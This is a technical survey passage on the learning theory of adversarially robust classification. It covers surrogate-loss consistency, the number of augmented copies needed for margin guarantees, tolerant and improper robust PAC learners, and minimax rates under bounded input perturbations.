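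For the ρ-margin loss, the best score is always at least ρ away from zero. For the shifted sigmoid, it is plus or minus infinity.

### Which distributions cause the failure

A convex loss fails on some distributions, but a user only needs it to work on their own. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) determines on which distributions it does work. An adversarial Bayes classifier, another name for a robust-optimal classifier, is unique up to degeneracy if all robust-optimal classifiers are equivalent in the sense given earlier. That is, for any two of them, every classifier that matches both wherever they agree is also robust-optimal.

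*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* gives an example of differences between classifiers that don't count under the definition. Class − has density 1/5 between −1/4 and 1/4, and class + has density 3/5 on the rest of the interval from −1 to 1, so class − makes up 10% of the data. With ε = 1/8, predicting + everywhere is robust-optimal and has a worst-case risk of 0.1. Predicting − on any part of the interval from −1/8 to 1/8 gives the same risk, because no + input can be moved into that interval and every − input, except possibly the single point 0, can still be moved to a place labelled +. Such an interval is called degenerate. Predicting − on a wider interval would protect some − inputs but expose at least three times as many + inputs. All the robust-optimal classifiers are therefore equivalent here.

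If two equally common classes have normal distributions with equal variance, the robust-optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy only when ε is less than half the distance between their means. For larger ε, or at exactly half the distance, always predicting + and always predicting − are both robust-optimal, with a worst-case risk of 1/2. A classifier that predicts + at a single point and − elsewhere lies between these two, but an attacker can use that point to cause more errors. If the two normal distributions have the same mean and different variances, the robust-optimal classifier is unique for every ε.

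Frank's theorem covers losses, such as the logistic and hinge losses, that are consistent for the ordinary risk but fail the exact condition. If the data distribution has a density, such a loss is consistent for the worst-case risk on that distribution if and only if the robust-optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The theorem assumes two classes, perturbation sets that are balls in some norm, and a learner that can choose any measurable function.

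Ties explain the result. If the robust-optimal classifier is unique, some least favourable distribution has no region of ties, so the best scores are nonzero almost everywhere on the moved data, and a version of the previous argument works. If it is not unique, there is a region of ties where a score of 0 is optimal. Frank then reuses the uniform-ball construction, picking a classifier that lies between two robust-optimal ones but is not robust-optimal itself, and giving it scores of 1/n and −1/n in that region.

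In the earlier example, the classes had normal distributions around 1 and −1, class + made up 60% of the data, and ε was 0.5. The moved densities are equal only at −0.41, so convex losses are consistent in this example.

One direction of the theorem does not require a density. If some least favourable distribution for the surrogate risk has no ties, every loss that is consistent for the ordinary risk is also consistent for the worst-case risk. This covers every problem in which the lowest worst-case risk is zero, such as the two-point example with ε = 0.5. It also covers the usual attacks on images if invariance holds for them, as Raghunathan and colleagues expect, and each image has only one correct label. Convex losses would then be consistent for these attacks, and the low accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would have to come from the sample, the family of models or the optimisation.

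It is harder to say how often ties occur in general. Frank describes a distribution whose Bayes classifier is unique but whose robust-optimal classifier is not unique for any ε > 0. She expects the robust-optimal classifier to be unique for small enough ε when the data are well-behaved and the Bayes classifier is unique, but this has not been proved. There is also no general method for finding all the robust-optimal classifiers in more than one dimension, so a user usually cannot check the condition.

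### Moving the threshold

Choosing the classification threshold after training makes convex losses usable on every distribution. In *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023), the classifier predicts + when the score is at least t, where t is chosen to minimise the worst-case risk. On the uniform ball, any t above 1/n turns f_n into a constant classifier, which is optimal.

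Their proof writes the worst-case surrogate risk as an integral over all thresholds t. The integrand is the worst-case risk of the classifier with threshold t, with errors on class + weighted by −φ′(t) and errors on class − weighted by −φ′(−t). The weights are equal at t = 0, so the integrand there is proportional to the risk the user wants to minimise. A function with almost the lowest surrogate risk can still give a bad classifier at t = 0, but not over a wide range of thresholds. The functions f_n give bad classifiers only for t between −1/n and 1/n.

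For the logistic loss, the resulting bound is

lowest worst-case risk of f over all thresholds − lowest possible worst-case risk ≤ 1.22 √(excess surrogate risk)

where the excess surrogate risk is the amount by which the worst-case surrogate risk of f exceeds its minimum. An excess of 0.0001 guarantees a worst-case risk within about 0.012 of the optimum. The bound allows noisy labels and very general perturbation sets. Li and Telgarsky also prove that adversarial training with the logistic loss can bring a network with one hidden layer arbitrarily close to the lowest surrogate risk, provided that training stops early and the attack always finds the worst perturbation.

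The learner has to choose only one extra number, the threshold, and could do so on held-out data. It would then have to estimate the worst-case risk at each candidate threshold, and a weak attack could make a bad threshold look safe.

### How fast the error falls

Consistency does not establish how small the surrogate risk must be for the worst-case risk to be acceptable. For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed found that the excess worst-case risk is at most the excess surrogate risk. This bound follows by subtraction, because the ρ-margin loss is never below the 0-1 loss and the worst-case risks under the two losses have the same minimum.

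Frank extended this to other losses in her 2025 paper on surrogate risk bounds. If a loss meets the exact condition, then on every distribution

excess worst-case risk ≤ 2.62 × excess surrogate risk / (φ(0) − inf over α of [φ(α) + φ(−α)]/2)

where 2.62 stands for (3 + √5)/2. The factor is about 11 for the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1, and it grows without limit as the shift tends to zero. It is 5.2 for the ρ-margin loss, although the direct argument gives 1, so the general constant is not the best possible for every loss.

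Convex losses also have linear bounds if the attacker cannot create near-ties. When the lowest achievable worst-case risk is zero, a classifier's worst-case risk is at most its surrogate risk divided by φ(0), a factor of 1.44 for the logistic loss. More generally, if the probability of class + is at least a distance a from 1/2 almost everywhere under some least favourable distribution for the surrogate risk, a linear bound holds with a factor that depends on a. In one of Frank's examples, the inputs are uniform on two separated intervals, class + has probability 1/4 on the left and 3/4 on the right, and ε is less than half the gap between them. Here a = 1/4, and the factor for the logistic loss is about 20.

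If the probability of class + comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 but equals it with probability zero, Frank proves a weaker bound that depends on how much of the moved data lies near a tie. For two equally common classes with normal distributions, means μ₀ < μ₁ at most √2 standard deviations apart, and ε below half that distance, the share of the moved data within z of a tie is at most

16σ²z / (μ₁ − μ₀ − 2ε)

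With the logistic loss, the bound on the excess worst-case risk then shrinks roughly as the fourth root of the excess surrogate risk, so halving the bound requires reducing the excess surrogate risk about sixteenfold. The bound becomes useless as ε approaches half the distance between the means, where consistency itself fails. Part of the slowness would remain without an attacker, because smooth convex losses such as the logistic loss generally guarantee only a square-root rate for the ordinary risk. It is an open question whether Frank's bounds can be improved.

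### Restricted families of classifiers

All of these theorems compare the learner with the best measurable function, but a real learner must choose from a family H, such as linear functions or networks of a given size. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, collects work with Awasthi, Mao and Mohri on bounds that account for H. An H-consistency bound limits the excess target risk of every h in H by a function Γ of its excess surrogate risk, with both excesses measured from the best member of H.

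Γ can depend on the family. For ordinary classification with linear functions and the ρ-margin loss, Γ multiplies its argument by ρ/min(B, ρ), where B is the largest constant term the family allows. If B is half of ρ, the factor is 2.

The general bounds also contain a minimisability gap for each of the two losses. This is the lowest risk that one member of H can achieve on the whole distribution, minus the average of the lowest values achievable at each input separately. In symbols,

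excess target risk + target gap ≤ Γ(excess surrogate risk + surrogate gap)

The gap is zero for the ordinary 0-1 loss when all measurable functions are allowed, but it is usually positive under attack. In the two-point example with ε = 1.2, a classifier can protect either input but not both. Each input's separate minimum is therefore zero, while the lowest worst-case risk is 1/2, so the gap is 1/2.

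The bound's usefulness then depends on the surrogate's gap. For the ρ-margin loss, this gap is also 1/2 and Γ is the identity, so the gaps cancel. For the logistic loss, the gap is 0.693 and Γ divides by 0.693, so the bound allows an excess worst-case risk of 1/2 even when the excess surrogate risk is zero. The functions with scores of 1/n and −1/n have exactly that excess worst-case risk.

Zhong reports that, for most families used in practice, no informative bound of this kind exists for the worst-case versions of convex losses or the unshifted sigmoid. The worst-case ρ-margin loss does have bounds for linear functions and for networks with one hidden layer, but they do not always imply consistency, because the gaps need not cancel. Awasthi and colleagues had earlier found a class of linear functions for which no surrogate based on the worst perturbation is consistent, as Frank and Niles-Weed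 noted in 2022.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong also designed new losses for training networks under attack. They added a smooth term for the perturbations to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy (the multi-class logistic loss). The resulting smooth adversarial losses have H-consistency bounds. In experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the new losses gave higher accuracy than TRADES, a leading adversarial training method, both on unaltered images and under attack. This held in every setting, averaged over three runs. A loss with such a guarantee can therefore work well in practice, though the added term may have improved accuracy for reasons unrelated to the guarantee.

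### More than two classes

Zhong proves worst-case H-consistency bounds for three kinds of multi-class loss. Max losses compare the correct class's score with the highest score among the other classes, sum losses sum a penalty over the incorrect classes, and constrained losses require the scores to sum to zero. The exact condition and the uniqueness theorem have no multi-class counterpart, and Frank lists the problem as open. The two-class proofs rely on the minimax theorem, which can fail for deterministic classifiers when there are three classes.

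Cross-entropy is not consistent in the triangle example, where three equally likely classes sit at the corners and the attacker can bring any two of them together but never all three. Its lowest worst-case value is log 2, which a model attains by giving probability 1/2 to each of two classes wherever their perturbation sets overlap. If the model shifts these probabilities very slightly, favouring one class in part of each overlap and the other class in the rest, its cross-entropy stays close to log 2. But an attacker can then make the model's top-ranked class wrong for every input, so the worst-case risk is 1, compared with 2/3 for the best deterministic classifier. If the model instead draws its answer at random from its probabilities after the attack, the error is close to 1/2, the lowest that any randomised classifier can achieve on this problem.

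## How many random copies does a worst-case guarantee need?

If coverage holds, random copies eventually reach every region of a perturbation set, but training uses only finitely many. Between those copies, the classifier can make any predictions its family allows, and an attacker can look for errors there.

### Linear classifiers

Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, measure robustness by the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest original training input. A classifier that labels the originals correctly with margin m withstands any shift of them shorter than m. Suppose that some linear classifier separates the two classes, and let M be the largest margin that a linear separator can have. The learner may return any linear classifier that fits both the originals and the copies, so the guaranteed margin is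 the smallest margin among all of these. Without copies it is zero, because the boundary can pass straight through an original. (A point on the boundary counts as correct for either class.)

This is a harsh standard. A support vector machine finds the separator with margin M directly, without any copies. Rajput and colleagues start with linear classifiers because the best separator is known for them. Enforcing a margin efficiently and provably for general classifiers was still an open problem.

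In d dimensions, a positive guaranteed margin requires at least d + 1 added points. With fewer, we can turn and shift the boundary until it touches an original point while every added point stays on its correct side. If we know the best separator, d + 1 points can also guarantee the full margin M. In the plane, for example, we can put two points labelled + on the best line and a point labelled − between them, so that no other line fits all three. This only shows what is possible, since a user who already knows the best separator has no reason to augment.

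Ordinary augmentation keeps each copy within some distance r of its original, and then d + 1 copies can be far too few. Take r = 1 and place three inputs of class + on the curve y = x², at x = 3, 10 and 24, with class − far below them. The tangent at (10, 100) separates the classes with margin zero. It passes 2.4 away from (3, 9) and 9.8 away from (24, 576), so only a copy of (10, 100) can rule it out. Likewise, only a copy of the point each of the other tangents touches can rule that tangent out. The curve has room for any number of such points, so some data sets need at least one copy of every original.

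### Random copies on a sphere

Now let each copy be x + z, where z has length r and a random direction. Rajput and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a total of N copies guarantees a margin of at most

r √((2 ln N + 2 ln(1/δ)) / d)

The reason is that a random direction in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. The probability that z moves a copy more than a distance m towards the best separator is at most exp(−dm²/2r²). If N times this probability equals δ, most likely no copy moves that far. For m below M, we can therefore shift the best separator towards class + until it is only m away from the nearest original. The shifted separator still fits every copy, so the learner might return it.

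A CIFAR-10 image has dimension d = 3,072. With δ = 0.05, a million copies (twenty for each of the 50,000 training images) guarantee a margin of at most about 0.10r. Under the bound, guaranteeing a margin of r/2 requires at least about 10^165 copies.

The bound limits the margin relative to the length of the noise, so longer noise can help. To guarantee a margin of 0.5 with a million copies, the noise must be at least 4.8 long. Nearly all of that length moves the copies parallel to the boundary, which does no harm if the boundary is flat. By the same probability estimate, if the noise is no longer than about 9.5M, the best separator still classifies all million copies correctly with probability at least 95%. This safe length grows like M√(d / ln N).

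Much longer noise makes the classes linearly inseparable. Rajput and colleagues consider a data set with one input in each class, 2M apart. If the + input has at least 16d copies and the noise is longer than about 15√d times M, then no linear classifier fits the data, except with probability at most 2exp(−d/6). At that length, more than 3/8 of the + copies are expected to land beyond the − input. These copies also scatter sideways in all directions, so together with the + original they surround the − input, and no flat boundary can separate it from them. For d = 3,072, the theorem applies from a length of about 830M, so neither result covers lengths between 9.5M and about 830M.

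Within the safe range, polynomially many copies are enough. If an original has N random copies and N is at least some constant times d, then with high probability the copies surround a ball around the original of radius

(r / 2√2) √(ln(N/d) / d)

If a linear classifier gives all the copies the same label, it must also give that label to every point in their convex hull, including the ball. The ball's radius is therefore a guaranteed margin. With N = d² copies of each original and noise of length (M/2)√(d / ln N), this radius is M/8.

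The total number of copies is then nd² for n originals. With 50,000 originals in 3,072 dimensions, that is about 470 billion, which is far less than 10^165 but still more than most users can train on. Rajput and colleagues do not settle whether nd² copies are necessary, since their lower bounds grow only linearly in n and in d. Clustered data need fewer copies, because perturbing one representative of each small cluster is enough.

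### Boundaries that can bend

A sufficiently flexible classifier can fit any number of copies and still misclassify points right next to an original. Rajput and colleagues therefore consider only classifiers that are respectful at scale R, meaning that whenever some training points of one class, copies included, fit inside a ball of radius R, the classifier gives that class's label to everything between them. Linear separators satisfy this at every scale, and the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier satisfies it when R is less than half the distance between the classes. For neural networks, Rajput and colleagues cite some empirical support from an experiment in which deep networks often kept the same label along straight lines between points of one class.

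For respectful classifiers, some data sets need d + 1 copies of every original instead of one. Placing d + 1 copies at the corners of a simplex (a triangle in the plane, a tetrahedron in space) around each original, at most R away from it, is enough to guarantee a positive margin. Random copies again guarantee the margin given by the surrounded ball if r is at most R.

This last condition removes most of the benefit of long noise, because the polynomial bound for linear classifiers depended on letting the noise grow with √d. If r exceeds R, there are data sets on which even infinitely many copies guarantee nothing, because a classifier can be right at the original and near the edge of the ball but wrong in between. Rajput and colleagues also show that, for one input in each class, the guaranteed margin from random copies is at most a constant times r√(ln(2N/d)/d). So if r must stay below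 a fixed R, guaranteeing a margin that is a fixed fraction of r requires exponentially many copies in d.

### Perturb and smooth

A margin on the training inputs does not by itself protect new inputs. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, use random copies to prove a guarantee for new inputs. Their guarantee compares the learner's error under attacks of radius r with the error of the best classifier in the family under attacks of radius (1+γ)r, where γ is the tolerance. They argue that users give up little by allowing this tolerance, because people seldom know the exact radius within which labels stay the same.

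Their perturb-and-smooth algorithm has three steps:

1. Replace each training input with one copy, drawn uniformly from the ball of radius (1+γ)r around it.
2. Train an ordinary, non-robust learner on the copies.
3. For a new input, return the label that the trained classifier gives to most of the ball of radius γr around it.

The theorem assumes that some classifier in the family has zero worst-case risk at radius (1+γ)r. The copies are then ordinary training data that this classifier fits perfectly. With enough copies, the learner's classifier h has a small augmented risk.

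The vote in the third step turns a small augmented risk into a small worst-case risk. Suppose the attacker moves x to z. The small ball around z lies inside the large ball around x and fills a fraction (γ/(1+γ))^d of its volume. If h mislabels less than a third of that fraction of the large ball, then it mislabels less than a third of the small ball, so the vote at z is correct. This holds for every z within r of x. An attack can therefore succeed only on inputs where h mislabels a larger share of the copies, which gives

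worst-case risk of the smoothed classifier at radius r ≤ 3(1 + 1/γ)^d × augmented risk of h

To bring the worst-case risk down to a with probability 1 − δ, the algorithm needs a number of examples of the order of

(1 + 1/γ)^d × (VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / a

There is only one copy per example, so this is also the number of copies. In two dimensions with γ = 0.25, the factor (1 + 1/γ)^d is 25. In ten dimensions it is nearly 10 million. For CIFAR-10 images it exceeds 10^900 even with γ = 1, where the comparison radius is twice the attacker's. (The theorem also covers other spaces with a notion of distance, where a quantity called the doubling dimension replaces d.)

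An ordinary learner can need exponentially many copies, so the exponential factor is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose that all the data sit at one point x of class +, and that the family contains only two classifiers. One always predicts +. The other predicts + everywhere except in a ball of radius γr around some point z within the attacker's reach. An ordinary learner cannot tell them apart until a copy lands in that ball, which takes about (1 + 1/γ)^d copies on average. If it picks the wrong one, the vote at z is wrong too. Randomised smoothing avoids this dependence on the dimension, but only by using much longer noise vectors.

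### Why the method fails without tolerance

Ashtiani and colleagues use a threshold example to show that the tolerance is essential. Let the inputs be −1 and +1, with opposite labels and equal probability, and let the attacker move an input by any distance less than 1. A threshold at exactly 0 has zero worst-case risk, and any other threshold between the inputs has a worst-case risk of 1/2. Without tolerance, the copies come from the same intervals that the attacker can reach. Any finite number of them leaves a small gap around 0, and an ordinary learner may put the threshold anywhere in that gap. The learner is guaranteed to choose 0 only if a copy lands exactly there, which has probability zero. Smoothing doesn't help, because a vote over a symmetric interval doesn't move the threshold.

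If the attacker's radius drops to 0.8 and γ = 0.25, the copies still reach a distance of 1, but any threshold between −0.2 and 0.2 now has zero worst-case risk. With 100 training examples, the probability that no copy falls between 0 and 0.2 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and the probability is the same for the interval from −0.2 to 0. So with a probability of nearly 99%, any threshold that fits the copies has zero worst-case risk.

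For thresholds, the tolerance alone would be enough. The vote matters for richer families, where the copies may miss a thin region of errors but the correct labels around it outnumber the wrong ones in the vote.

### Searching for the worst copies

Several learners avoid the exponential number of examples by replacing random draws with a search over the whole ball. In the same paper, Ashtiani and colleagues treat the balls of radius (1+γ)r around the training inputs as the data. They use boosting, which trains a series of classifiers, each concentrating on earlier mistakes, and combines them by a vote. Smoothing works only if the vote mislabels no more than an exponentially small share of each ball. Boosting's error falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so that number has to grow only in proportion to d. The number of examples then grows like d·log(1 + 1/γ), apart from logarithmic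 factors, and the guarantee no longer requires a classifier with zero worst-case risk. For CIFAR-10 images and γ = 0.25, d·log(1 + 1/γ) is about 4,900, while (1 + 1/γ)^d is about 10^2,147.

*Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler procedure based on robust empirical risk minimisation, which picks the classifier in the family with the fewest worst-case errors on the training set. The procedure first enlarges every perturbation set, which can have any shape, by a random distance of up to γ. Here γ is an absolute distance, not a proportion of r. The learned classifier's worst-case risk on the original sets approaches that of the best classifier in the family on sets enlarged by the full γ.

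The theorem requires a regular family, which means that for some fixed radius, every point lies in or on the edge of a ball of that radius where the classifier assigns only one label. This condition rules out slivers and isolated errors but allows any smooth boundary that does not bend too sharply or come too close to itself.

Regularity lets the proof use a finite grid in place of the whole perturbation set. If the classifier errs at some point, it errs throughout a ball that touches the point, and a fine enough grid has a point in that ball. The number of grid points is exponential in d, but the number of examples depends only on the logarithm of that number and so grows roughly in proportion to d. The random enlargement is there because the lowest achievable training error might jump at some particular distance, and a randomly chosen distance is unlikely to fall just beyond a large jump.

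*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) removes the regularity condition by using the vote again. Its learner minimises the number of worst-case training errors at radius (1+γ)r, then smooths the resulting classifier over balls of radius γr. If the smoothed classifier errs somewhere within r of x, the unsmoothed classifier must err on at least half of a small ball, and a suitable finite set of points would include one where it errs. These points appear only in the proof, so the learner never has to construct them. The result holds for any family of finite VC dimension, if some member has zero worst-case risk at radius (1+γ)r.

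If no member does, a second version of the learner uses an actual grid, fine enough that every input has a grid point within γr. It minimises the worst-case training error over the grid points within (1+γ)r of each example, then gives each new input the label of its nearest grid point. The search becomes impractical in high dimensions. With γ = 1, the ball around each example contains about 250,000 grid points in ten dimensions, and more than 10^1,800 for a CIFAR-10 image.

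| Learner | Guarantee holds for attacks within | Compared with the best classifier for | Extra condition | Growth of the number of examples with d and γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb-and-smooth | r | (1+γ)r | Some classifier has zero worst-case risk at (1+γ)r | (1 + 1/γ)^d |
| Boosting and smoothing | r | (1+γ)r | None | d·log(1 + 1/γ) |
| Robust minimisation on randomly enlarged sets | The original set | The set enlarged by a distance γ | Regular family | d·log(d/γ) |
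| Robust minimisation and smoothing | r | (1+γ)r | Some classifier has zero worst-case risk at (1+γ)r | d·log(1 + 1/γ) |
| Robust minimisation on a grid | r | (1+γ)r | None | d·(log(1 + 1/γ) + log d) |

All five guarantees assume a finite VC dimension, and the last column leaves out other logarithmic factors. Only the learner for regular families is proper, meaning that it always returns a member of the family. The others change the classifier after training, and Ashtiani and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that some such step is unavoidable in general. For any input dimension and attack radius, there is a family of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn, even with tolerance and with ordinary balls as the perturbation sets.

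Only perturb-and-smooth works with random copies and an ordinary learner. The three methods based on robust minimisation assume the learner can find the classifier with the fewest worst-case errors, and adversarial training only approximates that search. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, make the same assumption but do not need tolerance.

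Random draws cannot replace this search if the perturbation sets are unknown. Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct two problems with the same training data and almost the same perturbation sets. In one, the sets of the two classes are separate balls. In the other, each set also contains a small extra ball, and the two extra balls overlap, which changes the best classifier. A learner can tell the problems apart only if a draw lands in an extra ball. If the extra ball has a tenth of the main ball's radius, this happens at most about once in 10^d draws. For sets of diameter D, the learner needs at least on the order of (D/γ)^d draws, even with tolerance and any number of training examples.

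## How much data does worst-case training need?

A learner that can find the hardest copy of every training example exactly can carry out robust empirical risk minimisation. Whether the resulting classifier also withstands attacks on new examples depends on the family and the sample size.

Without an attacker, the amount of data needed depends on the family's VC dimension V, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. Classifiers that predict + above a threshold and − below it have V = 1, because none of them labels the lower of two points + and the higher one −. Ordinary empirical risk minimisation succeeds on every distribution exactly when V is finite, and the number of examples it needs grows roughly in proportion to V.

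When inputs can be adversarially perturbed, a finite VC dimension no longer guarantees that a proper learner, which must return a member of the family, will succeed. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, construct a family with VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, however large the sample.

### How every member of the family can fail

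This example uses 3,000 inputs of class + whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For every choice of 1,000 of these inputs, the family contains one classifier that predicts + everywhere except at one bad point in the perturbation set of each chosen input. No two classifiers share a bad point, and no original input is a bad point. If a classifier labels two points −, every other classifier therefore labels both +. The family cannot produce all four labellings of any pair, so V = 1.

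Now suppose the data is spread evenly over 2,000 of the 3,000 inputs, picked at random. The classifier whose bad points lie around the other 1,000 inputs has zero worst-case risk. A learner with 1,000 training examples can easily find a member of the family that withstands attack on all of them. But that classifier also has 1,000 bad points, which must lie around inputs the learner has not seen. At least half of the unseen inputs belong to the data, so on average at least 500 of the 2,000 inputs are open to attack, which is a worst-case risk of at least 1/4.

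Montasser and colleagues combine such families for all sample sizes into one family that still has V = 1. For any proper learner and any sample size, there is a distribution on which the learner's worst-case risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though some member of the family has zero risk on that distribution.

An improper learner, which may return a classifier from outside the family, can solve the 3,000-input problem by taking a majority vote among any three members. No two members share a bad point, so at every point, at least two of the three are right.

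### Learning by vote

Voting works in general. For every family of finite VC dimension and any perturbation sets, Montasser and colleagues prove that an improper learner can approach the lowest worst-case risk in the family. When some member has zero worst-case risk, their learner works as follows:

1. Run robust empirical risk minimisation on every small subset of the training data, each of a size proportional to V.
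2. Treat all the perturbed copies of the training inputs as data. Copies that receive the same answers from all of these classifiers are interchangeable, so only finitely many matter.
3. Use boosting to combine the classifiers into a vote in which at least 5/9 of the voters are right on every copy.

The vote withstands every attack on the training examples. It also generalises, because the learner could rebuild it from the few examples that produced the voters. If a classifier withstands every attack on 10,000 training examples and the learner can rebuild it from 50 of them, the bound puts its worst-case risk below 0.05 with 95% confidence.

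The number of voters depends on the dual VC dimension V\*, which swaps the roles of points and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers whose answers take every possible combination as the input point varies. For linear classifiers V\* is about as large as V, but for some families it reaches 2^(V+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for V = 10. The number of examples the 2019 learner needs is roughly proportional to V × V\*, so it can be exponential in V.

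Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, reduced the dependence on V to linear, but their learner receives the unlabelled test inputs in advance, and they compare its error with a more restrictive notion of the best achievable robust error. In August 2026, Montasser obtained a linear bound without these concessions by using bagging, which trains each voter on a random resample of the data. In his version, each voter is a robust minimiser, and each resample comes from an initial segment of the training set of random length. If some member of the family has zero worst-case risk, the vote's worst-case risk after n examples is at most of the order of V/n.

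| Learner | Examples needed for worst-case risk a | Runs of robust minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Single robust minimiser | Sometimes no number is enough | 1 |
| Boosting (2019) | V × V\* / a | n^V |
| Bagging (2026) | V / a | V\* |

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The bagging bound contains neither the input dimension nor the tolerance that the guarantees in the previous section relied on. The bagging runs are also independent, so they can happen in parallel, whereas boosting must happen in sequence.

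If an attacker had to choose one altered copy of every possible input before the learner drew its sample, the problem would reduce to ordinary learning on those copies. The robust minimiser would be right on the chosen copy of each training input, and its average error on the chosen copies of new inputs would be roughly V/n. An attacker facing a single classifier can instead choose after seeing where that classifier errs, and in the 3,000-input family every classifier has its own bad points. Voting over many resamples helps because it puts the attacker in nearly the same position as having to choose in advance. A successful attack then needs a point where half of the voters err, and most inputs have no such point.

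Montasser also proves that for some families, any learner that makes fewer than V\* runs has a worst-case risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, no matter how much data it has. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote among three classifiers is enough for an optimal guarantee. The VC dimension of a large neural network is typically in the millions, so the theorem would require far more networks than anyone could train. But the lower bound is proved for specially built families, and in 2019 Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper learning fails for any neural-network family of practical interest.

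### When one classifier is enough

A single robust minimiser succeeds if the training error is a reliable guide for the whole family at once. Uniform convergence means that, with high probability, the worst-case risk of every member lies within a of its average worst-case loss on the sample, where a tends to zero as the sample grows. Let f be the robust minimiser and g any other member. Then

risk of f ≤ training error of f + a ≤ training error of g + a ≤ risk of g + 2a

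The learned classifier is therefore within 2a of the best in the family, which makes robust empirical risk minimisation consistent relative to that family.

For a family of K classifiers and n examples, a standard bound gives a = √(ln(2K/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million classifiers, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a is 0.013. The formula is the same with or without an attacker, because whether the attacker can cause an error at a given input is also a loss that is either 0 or 1. The 3,000-input family has about 10^827 members, so with 1,000 examples the formula gives 0.98, which guarantees almost nothing.

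For infinite families, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension of the worst-case losses, and uniform convergence holds if this dimension is finite. The dimension is the size of the largest set of labelled examples such that, for every subset, some member of the family is open to attack on exactly the examples in that subset. For the 3,000-input family it is 1,000, although V is only 1.

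Worst-case training can also need less data than ordinary training. Suppose the family contains all classifiers on an infinite input space, so that V is infinite, and the attacker can move any input anywhere. Every classifier that uses both labels then fails on every example, so only the two constant classifiers matter, and a small sample is enough to compare them.

Small perturbation sets also limit how much data is needed. If each set has at most k members, the number of examples that robust empirical risk minimisation needs grows roughly as V × log k. Bagging removes the log k factor.

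### Assuming that the sample reveals the worst attack

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, replace this argument with an assumption they call A5. It states that, for the learned model, the altered distribution with the highest risk on the sample is also the one with the highest risk on the population. With this and several other assumptions, they prove that

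worst-case risk ≤ ordinary training error + D + φ

where D adds up, over the training examples, the distance between the model's outputs on the original and on its worst copy. The term φ is the usual allowance for a finite sample. The bound supports their method, which trains on the worst copy of each example and penalises the model for treating it differently from the original.

A5 is unnecessary when φ is defined for a finite family with the 0-1 loss, because the bound for K classifiers already covers the worst-case loss. A5 matters for infinite families, but can be false for them. In the 3,000-input problem, the learned classifier withstands every attack on the sample, so all attacks look equally harmless. But on the population, the attacks that move inputs to bad points are much worse than the others.

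Wang and colleagues acknowledge that A5 "appears very strong", but suggest that the success of adversarial training makes it milder in practice. Their experiments test it only lightly, with sets of five or six transformations. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the worst of five rotations was 15.3% without augmentation, 49.0% with it, and 51.1% with both augmentation and the penalty. With so few transformations, the factor log k is at most 1.8, so it matters little whether the worst one can be identified from the sample. The bound is also loose because D is a sum over the images. With 50,000 images, an average distance of 0.001 makes D equal to 50.

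### The best possible rates

The results so far compare the learner with a fixed family. Statisticians also ask how well any learner can do when the target is known only to be smooth. The minimax rate describes the smallest error that a learner can guarantee over all distributions meeting the stated conditions, as a function of the sample size n and the attacker's radius r.

In regression, let the true function g have smoothness β. For β up to 1, this means that moving the input by a distance t changes g by at most a constant times t^β, and for larger β the condition applies to its derivatives. Suppose also that the density of the inputs on a d-dimensional unit cube is bounded above and away from zero, and that the noise has light tails. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, show that the minimax rate for the squared error under attack is

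r^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d))

The second term is the rate without an attacker. The first term does not improve once β exceeds 1, because even a linear function changes in proportion to r when its input moves by r. For β = 1 and d = 2, the terms are r² and n^(−1/2), which are equal when r = 0.1 and n = 10,000. If the attacker is stronger than this, increasing n beyond 10,000 hardly reduces the error.

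Peng and Yang reach this rate by dividing the cube into cells and fitting a polynomial in each, with larger cells for stronger attacks. A version that chooses the cell size from the data achieves the same rate up to a logarithmic factor.

Classification differs because a tiny move across the boundary changes the loss from 0 to 1. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) bounds how far the worst-case risk of a classifier f exceeds the Bayes risk. This excess is at most the ordinary excess risk of f plus the probability that an input falls in the margin area of f, meaning within r of a point that f labels differently. It is at least half that sum.

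Their conditions concern η(x), the probability that x belongs to class +. It has smoothness β, and the probability that η(x) lies within t of 1/2 is at most a constant times t^α. The density of the inputs is again bounded above and away from zero, and α may not be too large relative to β and d. If αβ < 1, the minimax rate is

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1))

The attack term is r when αβ > 1. It is also r when αβ = 1, but with an extra logarithmic factor if β > 1. If the smoothness differs between directions, the roughest direction determines the attack term.

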